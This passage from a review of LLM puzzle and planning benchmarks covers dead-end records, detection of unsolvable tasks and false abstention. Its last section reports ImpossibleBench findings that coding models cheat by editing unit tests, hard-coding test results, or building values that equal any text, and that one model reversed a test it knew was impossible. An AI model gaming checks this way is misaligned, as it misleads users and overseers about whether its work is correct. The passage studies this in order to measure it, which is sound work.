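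A generous limit on illegal moves can make a model look better at correcting itself than it is. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) ends a game only after ten illegal moves in a row within one turn, and almost no model lost this way. It takes the rarity of these losses, despite frequent illegal moves, as a sign that a model corrects itself well. In a small game, though, random guessing would also usually avoid such a loss. In noughts and crosses with three of the nine squares free, a player who named squares at random would pick an occupied one ten times in a row less than 2% of the time.

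The rejection message matters too, because it may give the model new information. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the message for an illegal move includes the whole position in a standard chess notation. The notation shows whether castling is still allowed, which the default picture of the board does not. A model that makes an illegal move can therefore learn more about the position than one that makes only legal moves.

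Rejection can also backfire. The rejected move usually stays in the transcript, where the model reads it again before the next attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, measured the effect in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. Let P(a) be the probability that the model plays the failed move a before it sees any record of the failure, and P(a | record) the probability afterwards. The gain from the record is

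G = log P(a) − log P(a | record).

A useful record makes the failed move less likely, so G should be positive. Across eight small models, G averaged −1.38 per token (in natural logarithms), so the record made each token of the failed move about four times as likely (e^1.38 ≈ 4). Almost all of this effect came from the move's appearance in the transcript rather than from the message that it had failed. The effect occurred with illegal moves but not with legal moves that lost.

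Gumaan chose most of the failed moves by altering a correct one, so many were moves that the models would never have played. Showing one of these moves in the transcript made it the model's top choice in 22% of cases, up from none. When the model had already been about to play the failed move, the record made that move less likely, but the model still repeated it 38% of the time. Telling the models not to repeat a move had no effect. Describing the failure without writing out the move removed most of the problem on average.

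These eight models have at most 1.7 billion parameters each. Only four clearly showed the effect, and Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite, so the result may not carry over to the much larger models that Chai and colleagues tested. Still, it gives benchmark builders a reason to report how often a model repeats a move that the system has just rejected.

### Wording that closes the gaps

Chai and colleagues' results show how much the instructions can matter. They tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on positions that the two models had each won at least once with full information. GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of these games with full information and 9.5% in the restricted setting, while Gemini won 48.3% and 20.0%. The restricted setting also used a different prompt. When the models kept the original prompt but lost the board updates and the commands for inspecting the position, GPT-5.5 still won 38.1% and Gemini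 41.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from the prompt and the feedback, not from the missing board.

One or two sentences are enough to close each gap in the puzzle prompts. Where the table offers two wordings, either works, as long as the checker follows the same one.

| Open question | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|
| Which cell may the model fill? | You may fill any empty cell. The order does not matter. |
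| May it erase printed digits? | Never erase a digit from the initial puzzle. The solution must contain all of them. |
| What does "unsolvable" mean? | A grid is unsolvable if nobody can complete it by filling the empty cells without erasing anything. |
| Is any new position good enough? | If the grid is solvable, write one digit that keeps it solvable. |
| Which digit should it take back? | If the grid is unsolvable, erase the digit written last, even if the grid stays unsolvable. *Or:* erase one digit so that the grid becomes solvable. |
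| Are fractions allowed? | Intermediate results may be fractions. *Or:* every intermediate result must be a whole number. |
| What does a clue enter in a grid puzzle? | Enter only what follows from this clue and the current table. *Or:* enter any one arrangement that the clue allows. |
| What happens after an illegal move? | An illegal move ends the run. *Or:* an illegal move changes nothing, and the run ends after four in a row. |

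The two wordings for taking back a digit test different skills. A model told to erase the last digit can copy the previous grid from the prompt. If it is told instead to make the grid solvable again by erasing a digit, it must find the mistake, which is closer to what Chen and colleagues set out to measure. The second wording takes more work to mark, because the checker has to run a solver on the model's grid. The test builder must also leave out grids with two separate mistakes, since erasing one digit can't repair them.

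## When it is unclear what an explored dead end rules out

Every prompt that Chen and colleagues print includes one next position already known to fail, such as the Sudoku grid with a 1 in row 8, column 3. They include it to test whether a model can avoid a branch it has been warned about. To do that, the model has to know what the warning rules out, but the prompts can be read in several ways.

### What one record proves

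A position is unsolvable only if all its children are unsolvable, and a recorded dead end covers only one child. In the Game of 24, for example, adding 14 and 12 from the position 14, 12, 12 leads to the dead end 26, 12, but the position is still solvable because (14 − 12) × 12 = 24. A single recorded dead end therefore usually doesn't establish whether the current position is solvable.

Solvable and unsolvable positions both come with a record of an explored dead end, so the presence of a record doesn't indicate whether the current position is solvable. A model that treats it as evidence against solvability will lean towards "unsolvable" for no good reason.

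The wording of the yes-or-no prompt encourages this mistake. It tells the model to use the record "to make a more informed decision about the current state". It also describes the failed position as one that "leads to an unsolvable path", but that is true of many solvable positions, such as 14, 12, 12, where the step 14 + 12 leads to an unsolvable path. Elsewhere the prompt uses the stronger phrase "proven to be unsolvable", which is what Chen and colleagues mean.

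### Two ways to apply one clue

The puzzle about four films, which o1 wrongly called unsolvable, shows how a record can mislead. The films earned $2, $5, $8 and $11 million, and the clues are:

1. *Amerigo* made $6 million less than Hick Harmon's film.
2. *Zephyr Breeze* made $6 million more than *Amerigo*.
3. Micah Moreno's film made more than *Tippecanoe*.
4. Of Nan Norman's film and *Easy to Love*, one made $11 million and the other $2 million.

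In the current position, the player has used clue 4 to put Norman at $2 million and *Easy to Love* at $11 million. The recorded dead end, headed "Clue applied: 1", adds *Amerigo* at $5 million and Harmon at $11 million. This fails because clue 2 would then put *Zephyr Breeze* at $11 million, where *Easy to Love* already is.

But clue 1 only requires a gap of $6 million, which $2 million and $8 million also have. If *Amerigo* goes at $2 million and Harmon at $8 million, clue 2 puts *Zephyr Breeze* at $8 million. That leaves $5 million for *Tippecanoe*. Moreno's film must have made more than that, so Moreno goes at $11 million and Odette Olson takes the remaining place.

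| Earnings | Film | Director |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | *Amerigo* | Nan Norman |
| $5 million | *Tippecanoe* | Odette Olson |
| $8 million | *Zephyr Breeze* | Hick Harmon |
| $11 million | *Easy to Love* | Micah Moreno |

The decisive error was the misreading that Chen and colleagues blame, that *Amerigo* and Norman could not share a row. But o1 also cited the record, writing that the failed state "reinforces that applying Clue 1 after Clue 4 leads to an unsolvable path". It treated the failure of one way to apply clue 1 as a failure of the clue itself. The heading makes this mistake easy because it names the clue but not the entries. One output can't show whether o1 would have answered differently without the record.

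In the puzzle about six jugglers, a record with the same kind of heading does prove that the current position is a dead end. Clue 10 leaves only fourth place for Melissa, the record shows that fourth place fails, and every solution has to satisfy clue 10. To tell the two cases apart, a model has to work out how many ways there are to apply the clue.

### When the record gives away the answer

In the Sudoku next-move question, the record can make looking ahead unnecessary. Chen and colleagues print four such prompts with a solvable grid. In each one, exactly two digits fit the cell in the record without breaking a rule. The record rules out one, and the grid is labeled solvable, so the other must be correct.

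| Digits that fit | Recorded dead end | Correct digit | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | none |
| 3, 8 | 3 | 8 | o1 filled two other cells |
| 1, 9 | 1 | 9 | o1 wrote an illegal digit in another cell |
| 3, 7 | 7 | 3 | GPT-3.5 wrote the 7 |

A model could get all four right by elimination. Neither model did so in the printed answers, but Chen and colleagues chose those answers to illustrate errors, so we can't tell from them how often models use this shortcut. The shortcut also works less often early in a puzzle, when more digits fit each cell. Still, a correct next move in Sudoku is weaker evidence of planning when the prompt has excluded the only tempting alternative.

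### A record applies to a whole position

Elimination goes wrong if the model remembers the failed digit but forgets the grid around it. In one printed example, the player has written a wrong 9 in the seventh row of a Sudoku. The recorded dead end then adds a 4 in the next cell. Here are that row in the current grid, in the recorded dead end and in the solution:

```
current     1 6 8 | 7 9 . | 2 5 .
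recorded    1 6 8 | 7 9 4 | 2 5 .
solution    1 6 8 | 7 3 4 | 2 5 9
```

The 4 is correct. The recorded grid is a dead end only because it still contains the wrong 9. Once the player replaces the 9 with a 3, only a 4 fits in the next cell, so a model that had learned "4 fails here" would rule it out. In the other printed example with an unsolvable grid, the recorded dead end also adds a correct digit, a 6.

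The record of a dead end should sometimes cover positions that look different. In the Game of 24, the recorded position 26, 12 appears as ((5 + 9) + 12), 12. A player who starts with 5 + 12 and then adds 9 is also left with 26 and 12. Because the remaining numbers are the same, both positions are dead ends.

Graph colouring has a less obvious kind of equivalence. In the printed example with 24 vertices and eight colours, colours 7 and 8 are both unused two moves before the current position, so they are interchangeable at that point. The player then gives colour 7 to vertex 16 and colour 3 to vertex 17. The recorded dead end adds colour 8 at vertex 18, which leaves no colour for vertex 21. Swapping the colours of vertices 16 and 18 would also leave no colour for vertex 21. A program that compared the two lists of colours number by number would not detect that these dead ends are equivalent.

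The swap has to apply to the whole graph. In the current position, vertex 16 already has colour 7, so 7 and 8 are no longer interchangeable. Vertex 18 can take colour 7 but not 8, so a model that ruled out 7 because 8 failed would reject a good move.

### Whether the list is complete

Chen and colleagues describe their prompts as containing "some unsolvable child states", and each printed prompt lists one such state. A model that took the list as complete would treat every other legal move as safe. But in the Game of 24 example, eight of the nine remaining combinations also fail.

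In the colouring example, whether the record lists every dead end depends on which vertices the player may colour next. Vertex 21 has neighbours in the first seven colours, so it needs colour 8. Vertices 18, 20 and 23 are all joined to it and still have no colour. Giving colour 8 to any of them is legal but leaves no colour for vertex 21, and the record lists only vertex 18. If the player must colour the vertices in numerical order, however, vertex 18 is next and can take only colours 2, 7 or 8. Colours 2 and 7 both work, so the record is complete.

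### Proved unsolvable, or tried and abandoned

"Explored" can also mean that somebody tried a branch and gave up. For example, a player with 2 and 12 left in the Game of 24 might try 2 + 12 and 12 − 2, then write "explored, no solution found". The note is accurate, but the position is solvable because 2 × 12 = 24.

Game-playing programs deal with this by storing the result for each position they examine in a transposition table, along with how deep they searched. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a program can reuse a stored result if the earlier search went deep enough. Otherwise it searches again, trying the best move from the shallower search first. An incomplete result can therefore guide later searches, but it should not be treated as proof.

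The same caution applies to a language model's records of its own attempts. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes models that stop searching early or skip the region containing the solution. It also describes models that try to return to an earlier position but reconstruct it wrongly, which spoils the rest of the search.

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) has a model play Sokoban and write a short note about each attempt for use in the next one. The prompt suggests mentioning boxes stuck in corners, boxes pushed away from reachable targets, and loops to avoid. A position is lost once a box is in a corner that isn't a target, but pushing a box away from a target may only make the solution longer. If the note doesn't distinguish the two, the model may avoid a solvable position in its next attempt.

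### When the route matters

How the player reached a position affects whether it is solvable in chess, but not in Sudoku, graph colouring or the Game of 24. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) lists what a program needs to know besides where the pieces are and whose turn it is: castling rights, whether a pawn can be captured en passant, how long ago the last capture or pawn move was, and which earlier positions could count as repetitions.

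The project tried to save work by sharing results between different routes to the same board. When the routes also had to match on all this extra information, most of the apparent duplicates disappeared. With 10,000 searches, sharing avoided only 0.18% of the neural network's evaluations, and the program ran about 8% slower.

The fifty-move rule has a similar effect on chess endgame databases, which store the result of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Under this rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some databases ignore the rule. Suppose the stronger side needs 30 more moves to force a decisive capture. It has enough time to win if 10 moves have already counted towards the 50, but if 25 have, the defender can claim a draw first.

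A "win" in a database that ignores the fifty-move rule may be a draw in an actual game. A database draw can't become a win, because the rule only adds another way to draw. But if someone records "no win from here" when the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move is 25, the record may be wrong for the same board with a count of ten, because the stronger side has more moves left to force a win.

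Rules against repeating a position cause the graph history interaction problem. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) gives the example of Go, where the super-ko rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on how the game reached the current board, so a program that stores one value per board can use the wrong one.

Schepanowski and Ling create the same situation in the 8-puzzle by ending an attempt when a board repeats. For example, a player might start with the gap next to a corner, move it away from the corner, and keep going around the block of four squares that contains the corner. After 11 moves the gap is in the corner, where only two slides are possible. One recreates the previous board and the other recreates the starting board, so both end the attempt. The player has reached a dead end, although someone starting from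 this position could still solve it. Schepanowski and Ling clear the list of visited boards before each new attempt, so these dead ends don't carry over.

In all these cases, two identical boards are different states, because a complete description of a state includes whatever part of the history the rules use. A record of the board alone omits that history.

### Models with and without a record of failure

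Every printed FineReason prompt contains a record, so the benchmark's scores can't show whether the records help. Several experiments in 2026 compared models with and without some trace of an earlier failure. Most found that the trace did harm or made no difference, but none tested a proved dead end on its own.

Zhang and colleagues come closest, with the bolt-moving game in LongPuzzleBench. They took 24 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had the model retry each from the same starting board three times, once with no memory of the failure, once with the full history and once with a summary it wrote itself. None of the 126 retries, including those by two other models, completed the level. In 79% of retries, the model returned to exactly the same dead end, and having the full history didn't make this less likely.

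The level was lost because the free holes had run out, but none of the 24 summaries included this cause, which helps explain why they didn't improve the results. They all listed the clicks or a lack of information as the cause, and 15 included advice to continue with the failed plan. The experiment therefore shows that a poor record doesn't help, but it didn't test an accurate one. No attempt in any condition completed the level, so the experiment also couldn't have detected a small improvement in the completion rate.

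Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested models on 653 Games of 24 of moderate difficulty. Each model solved the puzzles with no earlier attempt in the prompt, with one wrong attempt, and with two. The prompts asked the models to check the attempts before writing a new solution. These are the percentages solved by three of the stronger models:

| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
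|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |

Telling the models that an attempt was wrong didn't remove the drop. Their new solutions also resembled the wrong ones more closely than solutions written from scratch did. GPT-5 and two Gemini models took only the competition mathematics tests, where they lost at most 7.5 points and sometimes nothing.

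A wrong attempt gives the model a whole solution to imitate, but it rules out much less than a dead-end record does. With the starting numbers 14, 12 and 12, the failed calculation 14 + 12 − 12 excludes only itself, while recording 26, 12 as a dead end excludes every continuation of 14 + 12.

Some of the harm may come simply from a longer prompt. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the effect of prompt length from that of the failures themselves using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused the model Qwen3-8B partway through a task and inserted either one to three failed actions with their error messages or neutral text of the same length, keeping the room and the number of actions left the same. The failed actions reduced the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. The simulator rejected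 these actions, so they correspond to illegal moves rather than dead ends.

Records of failure helped in two other experiments. In *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026), a model repeatedly improves programs for seven optimisation problems. Removing failed programs and their error reports from its memory lowered the average score by 8.37 points. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares lessons drawn from successful and failed runs in two simulated environments. Lessons from failures helped more than lessons from successes, and using both worked best.

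However, lessons from failures also did some harm. When the model received them without their evidence, its regression rate, which measures the harm from added memory, was 9.3% in one environment and 9.4% in the other. Linking each lesson to its source reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. The experiments differ too much to give a firm explanation, but a record may be more useful when it includes the reason for the failure.

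### A test of the record itself

To isolate the effect of a dead-end record, a tester could show a model the same puzzle position in five versions of the prompt:

- with no record
- with neutral text of the same length
- with the failed next position but no verdict on it
- with the failed next position and the words "proved unsolvable"
- with the failed move described in words and the same verdict.

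For the yes-or-no question, the most informative result would be how often the model calls a solvable position unsolvable. If it makes this mistake more often when the verdict appears, it is probably applying the verdict to the wrong position.

For the next-move question, the tester should count how often the model repeats the recorded move and how often it finds a good one. Some improvement would come from elimination alone. A player choosing at random among the ten combinations from 14, 12, 12 has a 10% chance of finding the right one, or 11% after ruling out one failure. In a Sudoku cell where two digits fit, the chance rises from 50% to 100%. Positions with many remaining moves would therefore give a clearer result.

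The version in words is worth including because FineReason prints the failed grid in the same format that the model must use for its answer, which makes the wrong answer easy to copy. Leaving the failed action out of the record helps with software commands, as it does in games. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that describing a failed command instead of quoting it removed 76% of the increase in small models' tendency to repeat it.

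Deleting the failure from the prompt altogether was worse. In a trial with one very small model on 24 tasks, the share of failed commands that exactly repeated an earlier failure rose from 31% to 80%. The model always chose its most likely output, so when the prompt returned to its earlier form, the model made the same mistake.

### A precise form for the record

A dead-end record should make the claim "γ(s, a) is unsolvable", where γ(s, a) is again the state that action a leads to from state s. It should specify four things:

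- **The position, s:** everything that affects the legal moves, including any relevant history.
- **The move, a:** the exact entries or changes, not just the clue behind them.
- **The evidence:** either a proof that no solution exists or the limit at which an unsuccessful search stopped.
- **The coverage:** whether the record includes equivalent positions, and whether the list contains every failing move.

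For the film puzzle, the record could read:

> Adding *Amerigo* at $5 million and Hick Harmon at $11 million to the table above leaves it with no solution. A program proved this by checking every way to fill the remaining empty cells. The proof rules out only these two entries together. There may be other ways to apply clue 1, and other moves may also fail.

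## How well models recognise that a goal cannot be reached

A recorded dead end warns the model about one failed branch. When a whole task is unsolvable, the model has to work out that every branch fails, and then report this instead of handing in a plan. Tests of this skill mix unsolvable tasks with solvable ones and measure two rates:

- **Detection rate, D:** the share of unsolvable tasks that the model calls unsolvable.
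- **False abstention rate, F:** the share of solvable tasks that the model calls unsolvable.

The detection rate (D) and the false abstention rate (F) mean little separately. A program that always answers "unsolvable" has a perfect detection rate but also gives that answer for every solvable task. One that answers "unsolvable" at random 30% of the time scores 30% on both. Only the gap, D − F, shows that the answers depend on the task. FineReason's recall is a detection rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest recall on Sudoku, but it also had a far higher false abstention rate than o1.

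Overall accuracy hides the problem in another way, because it depends on the mix of tasks. If a share u of them is unsolvable, a model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question is

uD + (1 − u)(1 − F).

When u is 10%, a model that never answers "unsolvable" scores 90%.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) describes a task where the mix of problems naturally lets a model score well by always giving the same answer. The model has to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Random formulas with few conditions per variable are nearly all satisfiable, and those with many are nearly all unsatisfiable, so a constant answer does very well on either group. The models kept predicting "satisfiable" even where almost no formula was, though o1 did so less. Testing on matched pairs, each with one satisfiable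 and one unsatisfiable formula, removes the advantage of a constant answer. If a model earns a point only when it gets both formulas right, a constant answer earns nothing, and random guessing earns at most a quarter of the points.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports the same bias in Llama3-70B, an older open model, which called 80.0% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable and correctly identified only 15.9% as unsatisfiable.

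### o1-preview and the impossible towers

OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024 with the claim that it could identify unsolvable problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on 100 small Blocksworld tasks, each made impossible by adding a condition of the form "block x is on block y" to the goal. The model was given the full task in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks to a program, so "A is on B" could not be read to include cases where A is on C and C is on B.

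The tests also included a disguised version with random strings for names. The last row of the table comes from 600 solvable tasks in each version.

| o1-preview's answer | Plain names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task, called unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable task, empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable task, full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable task, called unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

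The empty plans were a dot or a marker such as "[empty plan]", with no explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues counted them as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. That is reasonable, but a model might also write an empty plan to mean "there is no plan". Counting empty plans as "unsolvable" answers would raise detection on the plain tasks from 27% to 46%. Requiring a specific word for "unsolvable" would have removed the ambiguity.

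In Blocksworld, a player can put every block on the table and then build any arrangement, so a goal is unreachable only if it contradicts itself, for instance by asking for A on B and B on A. A careful reader can easily find the contradiction without planning any moves. Yet o1-preview missed most of the contradictions, even though it solved 97.8% of the solvable plain tasks. Its skill at finding plans didn't carry over to noticing when no plan existed.

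On the disguised tasks, the model's "unsolvable" answers carried almost no information about whether a task could be solved. Of these answers, 16 were correct and about 69 were wrong. The rates at which it gave this answer on unsolvable and solvable tasks differed by 4.5 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. For earlier models, both rates were generally 0% because they never called a task unsolvable.

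### Ten unsolvable tasks, 360 attempts

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how well models recognise unreachable goals across a wider range of tasks. They used 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains, with two unsolvable tasks per domain. The models received each task as an English description, while a hidden PDDL model was used to check whether each action was legal and whether a plan existed.

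The unsolvable tasks were solvable ones with small changes. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, one change removed the only truck in the destination city. In LoadBalancing, which assigns web traffic to servers, another lowered a server's capacity below the demand on it. In Blocksworld, one goal was a tower that went round in a circle. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, neither of the robot's two grippers was free or holding a ball, so the robot could never pick one up.

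Four models attempted each task with nine methods, six for writing a complete plan in advance and three for acting step by step. In 360 attempts at the ten unsolvable tasks, the models recognised only 32 times (8.9%) that the goal could not be reached.

| Domain | Detections, plan in advance (of 48) | Detections, step by step (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 | 2 |
| Gripper | 13 | 0 |
| Logistics | 1 | 0 |
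| LoadBalancing | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital | 7 | 5 |
| All | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

All 13 detections in Gripper came from the task with the useless grippers, and none came when the models acted step by step. Without that task, the detection rate for plans written in advance falls from 9.2% to 4.2%. The other unsolvable Gripper task, which has a locked room, went undetected by every model with every method. With only ten unsolvable tasks, the choice of a single task can double or halve the rate, and the 360 attempts are far from independent.

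In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly declared a task unsolvable only once. Such declarations were therefore very reliable, but the models hardly ever made them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 27 of the 32 correct detections of unsolvable tasks, and the best combinations of model and method detected four out of ten. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, led to no detections.

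The models also lost points by seldom answering "unsolvable". A program that gave that answer every time would succeed on ten of the 50 tasks. In the published figures, 16 of the 36 combinations of model and method succeeded on fewer than ten. A single success rate over all 50 tasks would rank that program above GPT-4o-mini with a direct prompt, which succeeded on six. This is a good reason to report the solvable and unsolvable tasks separately, as the study does.

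The result applies to an older kind of model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, none trained for long reasoning, because the prompting methods they were testing date from the time of such models. They note that reasoning models may behave differently, and newer tests show that they do.

### Reasoning models on tasks with no solution

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four methods to make 400 unsolvable tasks from 100 ordinary ones in which a model plans how to use software tools. The table shows the percentage of each kind of unsolvable task that each of five models refused, out of the 12 models tested.

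| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 | 64 |

Each of the 12 models refused between 60% and 80% of the contradictory tasks. For the other three kinds of impossible task, refusal rates ranged from 2% to 89%, so a single detection rate depends heavily on what makes the tasks impossible. A model can detect a contradiction from the request itself, but to detect a missing tool it first has to work out that the plan needs it.

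Better planners did not always refuse more unsolvable tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct complete plan for 64.1% of ordinary tasks and GPT-4o for 19.5%, but GPT-4o refused more of the unsolvable tasks in all four groups. This could mean that GPT-4o is better at spotting impossible requests, or only that it refuses more readily. The refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only unsolvable tasks. The benchmark also has no formal model of the tasks, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out, so nobody can prove that a model couldn't have found a way round a missing tool.

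*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) examined how often models call a solvable problem unsolvable and how often they do the reverse, using problems whose solvability a program can establish. One task is to match the members of two groups who have ranked each other, with ties allowed. A matching is "super stable" if no two people from opposite groups who are not matched to each other like each other at least as much as their own partners. Sometimes no such matching exists. For example, if each group has two people and none of them has a preference, every matching fails because it leaves two people apart who would be just as happy together.

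GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b were tested on equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable cases. With ten participants, GPT-5.2 identified the unsolvable cases well, probably because it could still try nearly every possibility. With 30, it dropped to the level of the other three. As the cases got larger, all four models got worse at both recognising when there was no solution and finding one when there was.

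Letting the models write and run code helped, but they didn't use the known fast algorithms for these problems. In small markets, their programs tried every matching. With 50 participants, the programs often exceeded the 20-minute limit. In the matching problem, the few that finished reported that solvable cases had no solution. A puzzle solver makes the same mistake when it labels a position unsolvable because its search found no solution, even though the search hasn't ruled one out.

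By late 2026 the strongest models were far better at solving puzzles. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of its test puzzles in April. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved most of a sample of 50 from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus. The detection rates of 2025's models may therefore be out of date too, although o1-preview's results suggest that detection ability can't be inferred from solving ability. Every puzzle in the October sample has a solution, so those runs didn't test whether models can recognise an unsolvable one.

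A test needs a third category besides right and wrong, for puzzles the model does not answer. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of its output allowance on 14 of the 50 Sudokus before giving an answer. On an unsolvable puzzle, this would look like a failure to recognise that no solution exists, even though the model had not claimed there was one.

### What the prompt invites the model to answer

A test builder can offer "unsolvable" as an answer, say nothing about it, or promise that a solution exists. This choice can change both rates even when the model's ability stays the same.

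Hosseini and colleagues compared the first two options. Models told to return nothing if no solution existed recognised more of the unsolvable cases, but they also declared more solvable cases impossible. The improvement therefore came partly from a greater tendency to answer that no solution existed. A test with only unsolvable cases would have shown the improvement but not the additional errors on solvable ones.

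The over-abstention also made feedback less useful. In a further experiment, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b could retry up to twice after a program identified the errors in their solution. This helped a good deal in a problem about swapping objects, where the models usually proposed a solution. It barely helped in the matching problem, because the models tended to declare at the outset that no solution existed, which left the program with nothing to correct.

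The kind of error also depends on the form of the answer. Hosseini and colleagues gave models a list of ready-made solutions that ended with "none of the above". No model chose that option when the list included a valid solution, but the models also chose it too rarely when the list didn't. When the same models had to build a solution themselves, they gave up too often.

Giving up can even be the best way to score. Suppose a correct plan and a correct "unsolvable" each earn one point, a share u of the tasks is unsolvable, and a model finds a plan for a share s of the solvable ones. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, always answering "unsolvable" beats always planning whenever

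u > (1 − u)s.

If half the tasks are unsolvable and a model can solve 20% of the rest, it scores 50% by answering "unsolvable" every time and 10% by attempting a plan every time. The benchmark's builder can remove this incentive to give up by reporting scores on solvable and unsolvable tasks separately, or by penalising a false "unsolvable" more than a failed plan.

A model may fail to declare a task unsolvable even when the prompt explains how. Every prompt in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included this explanation, but detection stayed under 10%.

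Pencil Puzzle Bench tests models in two settings. When the model works step by step, Waugh tells it twice that the puzzle is solvable and encourages it to reset the board instead of giving up. If the model stops to write a message before finishing, the program answers "Not done yet, keep going!!" and continues the run. The model can still give up by using a command that forfeits the puzzle. When the model must solve the puzzle in one answer, the prompt does not say that the puzzle is solvable.

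The prompt's promise that persistence will pay off is true, and it is reasonable in a test of solving. But it makes the two settings harder to compare. GPT-5.2 scored much higher when it worked step by step, but it also had a checking program, many more turns and this promise, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. The promise also makes the prompt unsuitable for unsolvable puzzles, because a model that correctly wrote "this is impossible" would contradict its instructions and be told to continue.

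Milder pressure may be enough to change a model's answer. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Llama3-70B called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable even more often under two prompts whose framing added pressure than under the neutral prompt.

### Impossible tasks as a trap for cheating

Unsolvable tasks can also reveal cheating, because if no honest answer can pass the checker, any answer that does pass must have exploited it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses such tasks to measure how often coding models cheat.

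They started from two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks a model to repair faults in real software projects. In both, short programs called unit tests check the model's code. Zhong and colleagues altered these tests to clash with the written instructions, in two ways:

- **One-off:** a single expected result is wrong. The instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test demands that 7 not be prime.
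- **Conflicting:** two tests contradict each other, for example by requiring f(2) to be both 4 and 5.

This gave 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 349 from SWE-bench, each in both versions. The models were prompted to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The pass rate therefore measures how often a model cheats, and a perfect score is 0%.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 49%. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so they weren't cheating simply because the work was too hard.

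Some models edited the tests despite the instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that registered as equal to any piece of text, which satisfied two contradictory tests at once.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect here. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The strict wording made less difference on SWE-bench, where Zhong and colleagues also tried giving the models a phrase that ended the run and called for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed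 much less. They also offered this option on the original, solvable tasks, which checks for false abstention in a way that a test made only of impossible tasks cannot. Performance on those tasks dropped only slightly.

A pass proves cheating only if the task is impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the official repair and the unrepaired code failed the altered tests, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes where either passed. However, the failure of the official repair doesn't show that every correct repair would fail. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions to check.

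One of the printed examples has such a gap. The task is to make an error message name the missing attribute, "random_attr", instead of the property that uses it, "prop". The altered tests require the message to match both "random_attr" and "prop". The testing tool searches for these words anywhere in the message, so an error saying that "random_attr" is missing and that "prop" uses it would pass. It is debatable whether that breaks the instructions, but it is hardly cheating. A few such cases wouldn't explain a rate of 54%, especially as the transcripts contain many blatant tricks, but a low cheating rate does need checking against the individual passes.

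A low cheating rate also doesn't prove honesty, because a model may try to cheat and fail. A model that cheats may still have noticed the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a test that required something impossible in Python. It wrote a comment correctly explaining why the requirement made no sense, then reversed the test so that its code would pass. Under the definition at the start of this section, this counts as a missed detection, even though the model had correctly identified the problem.

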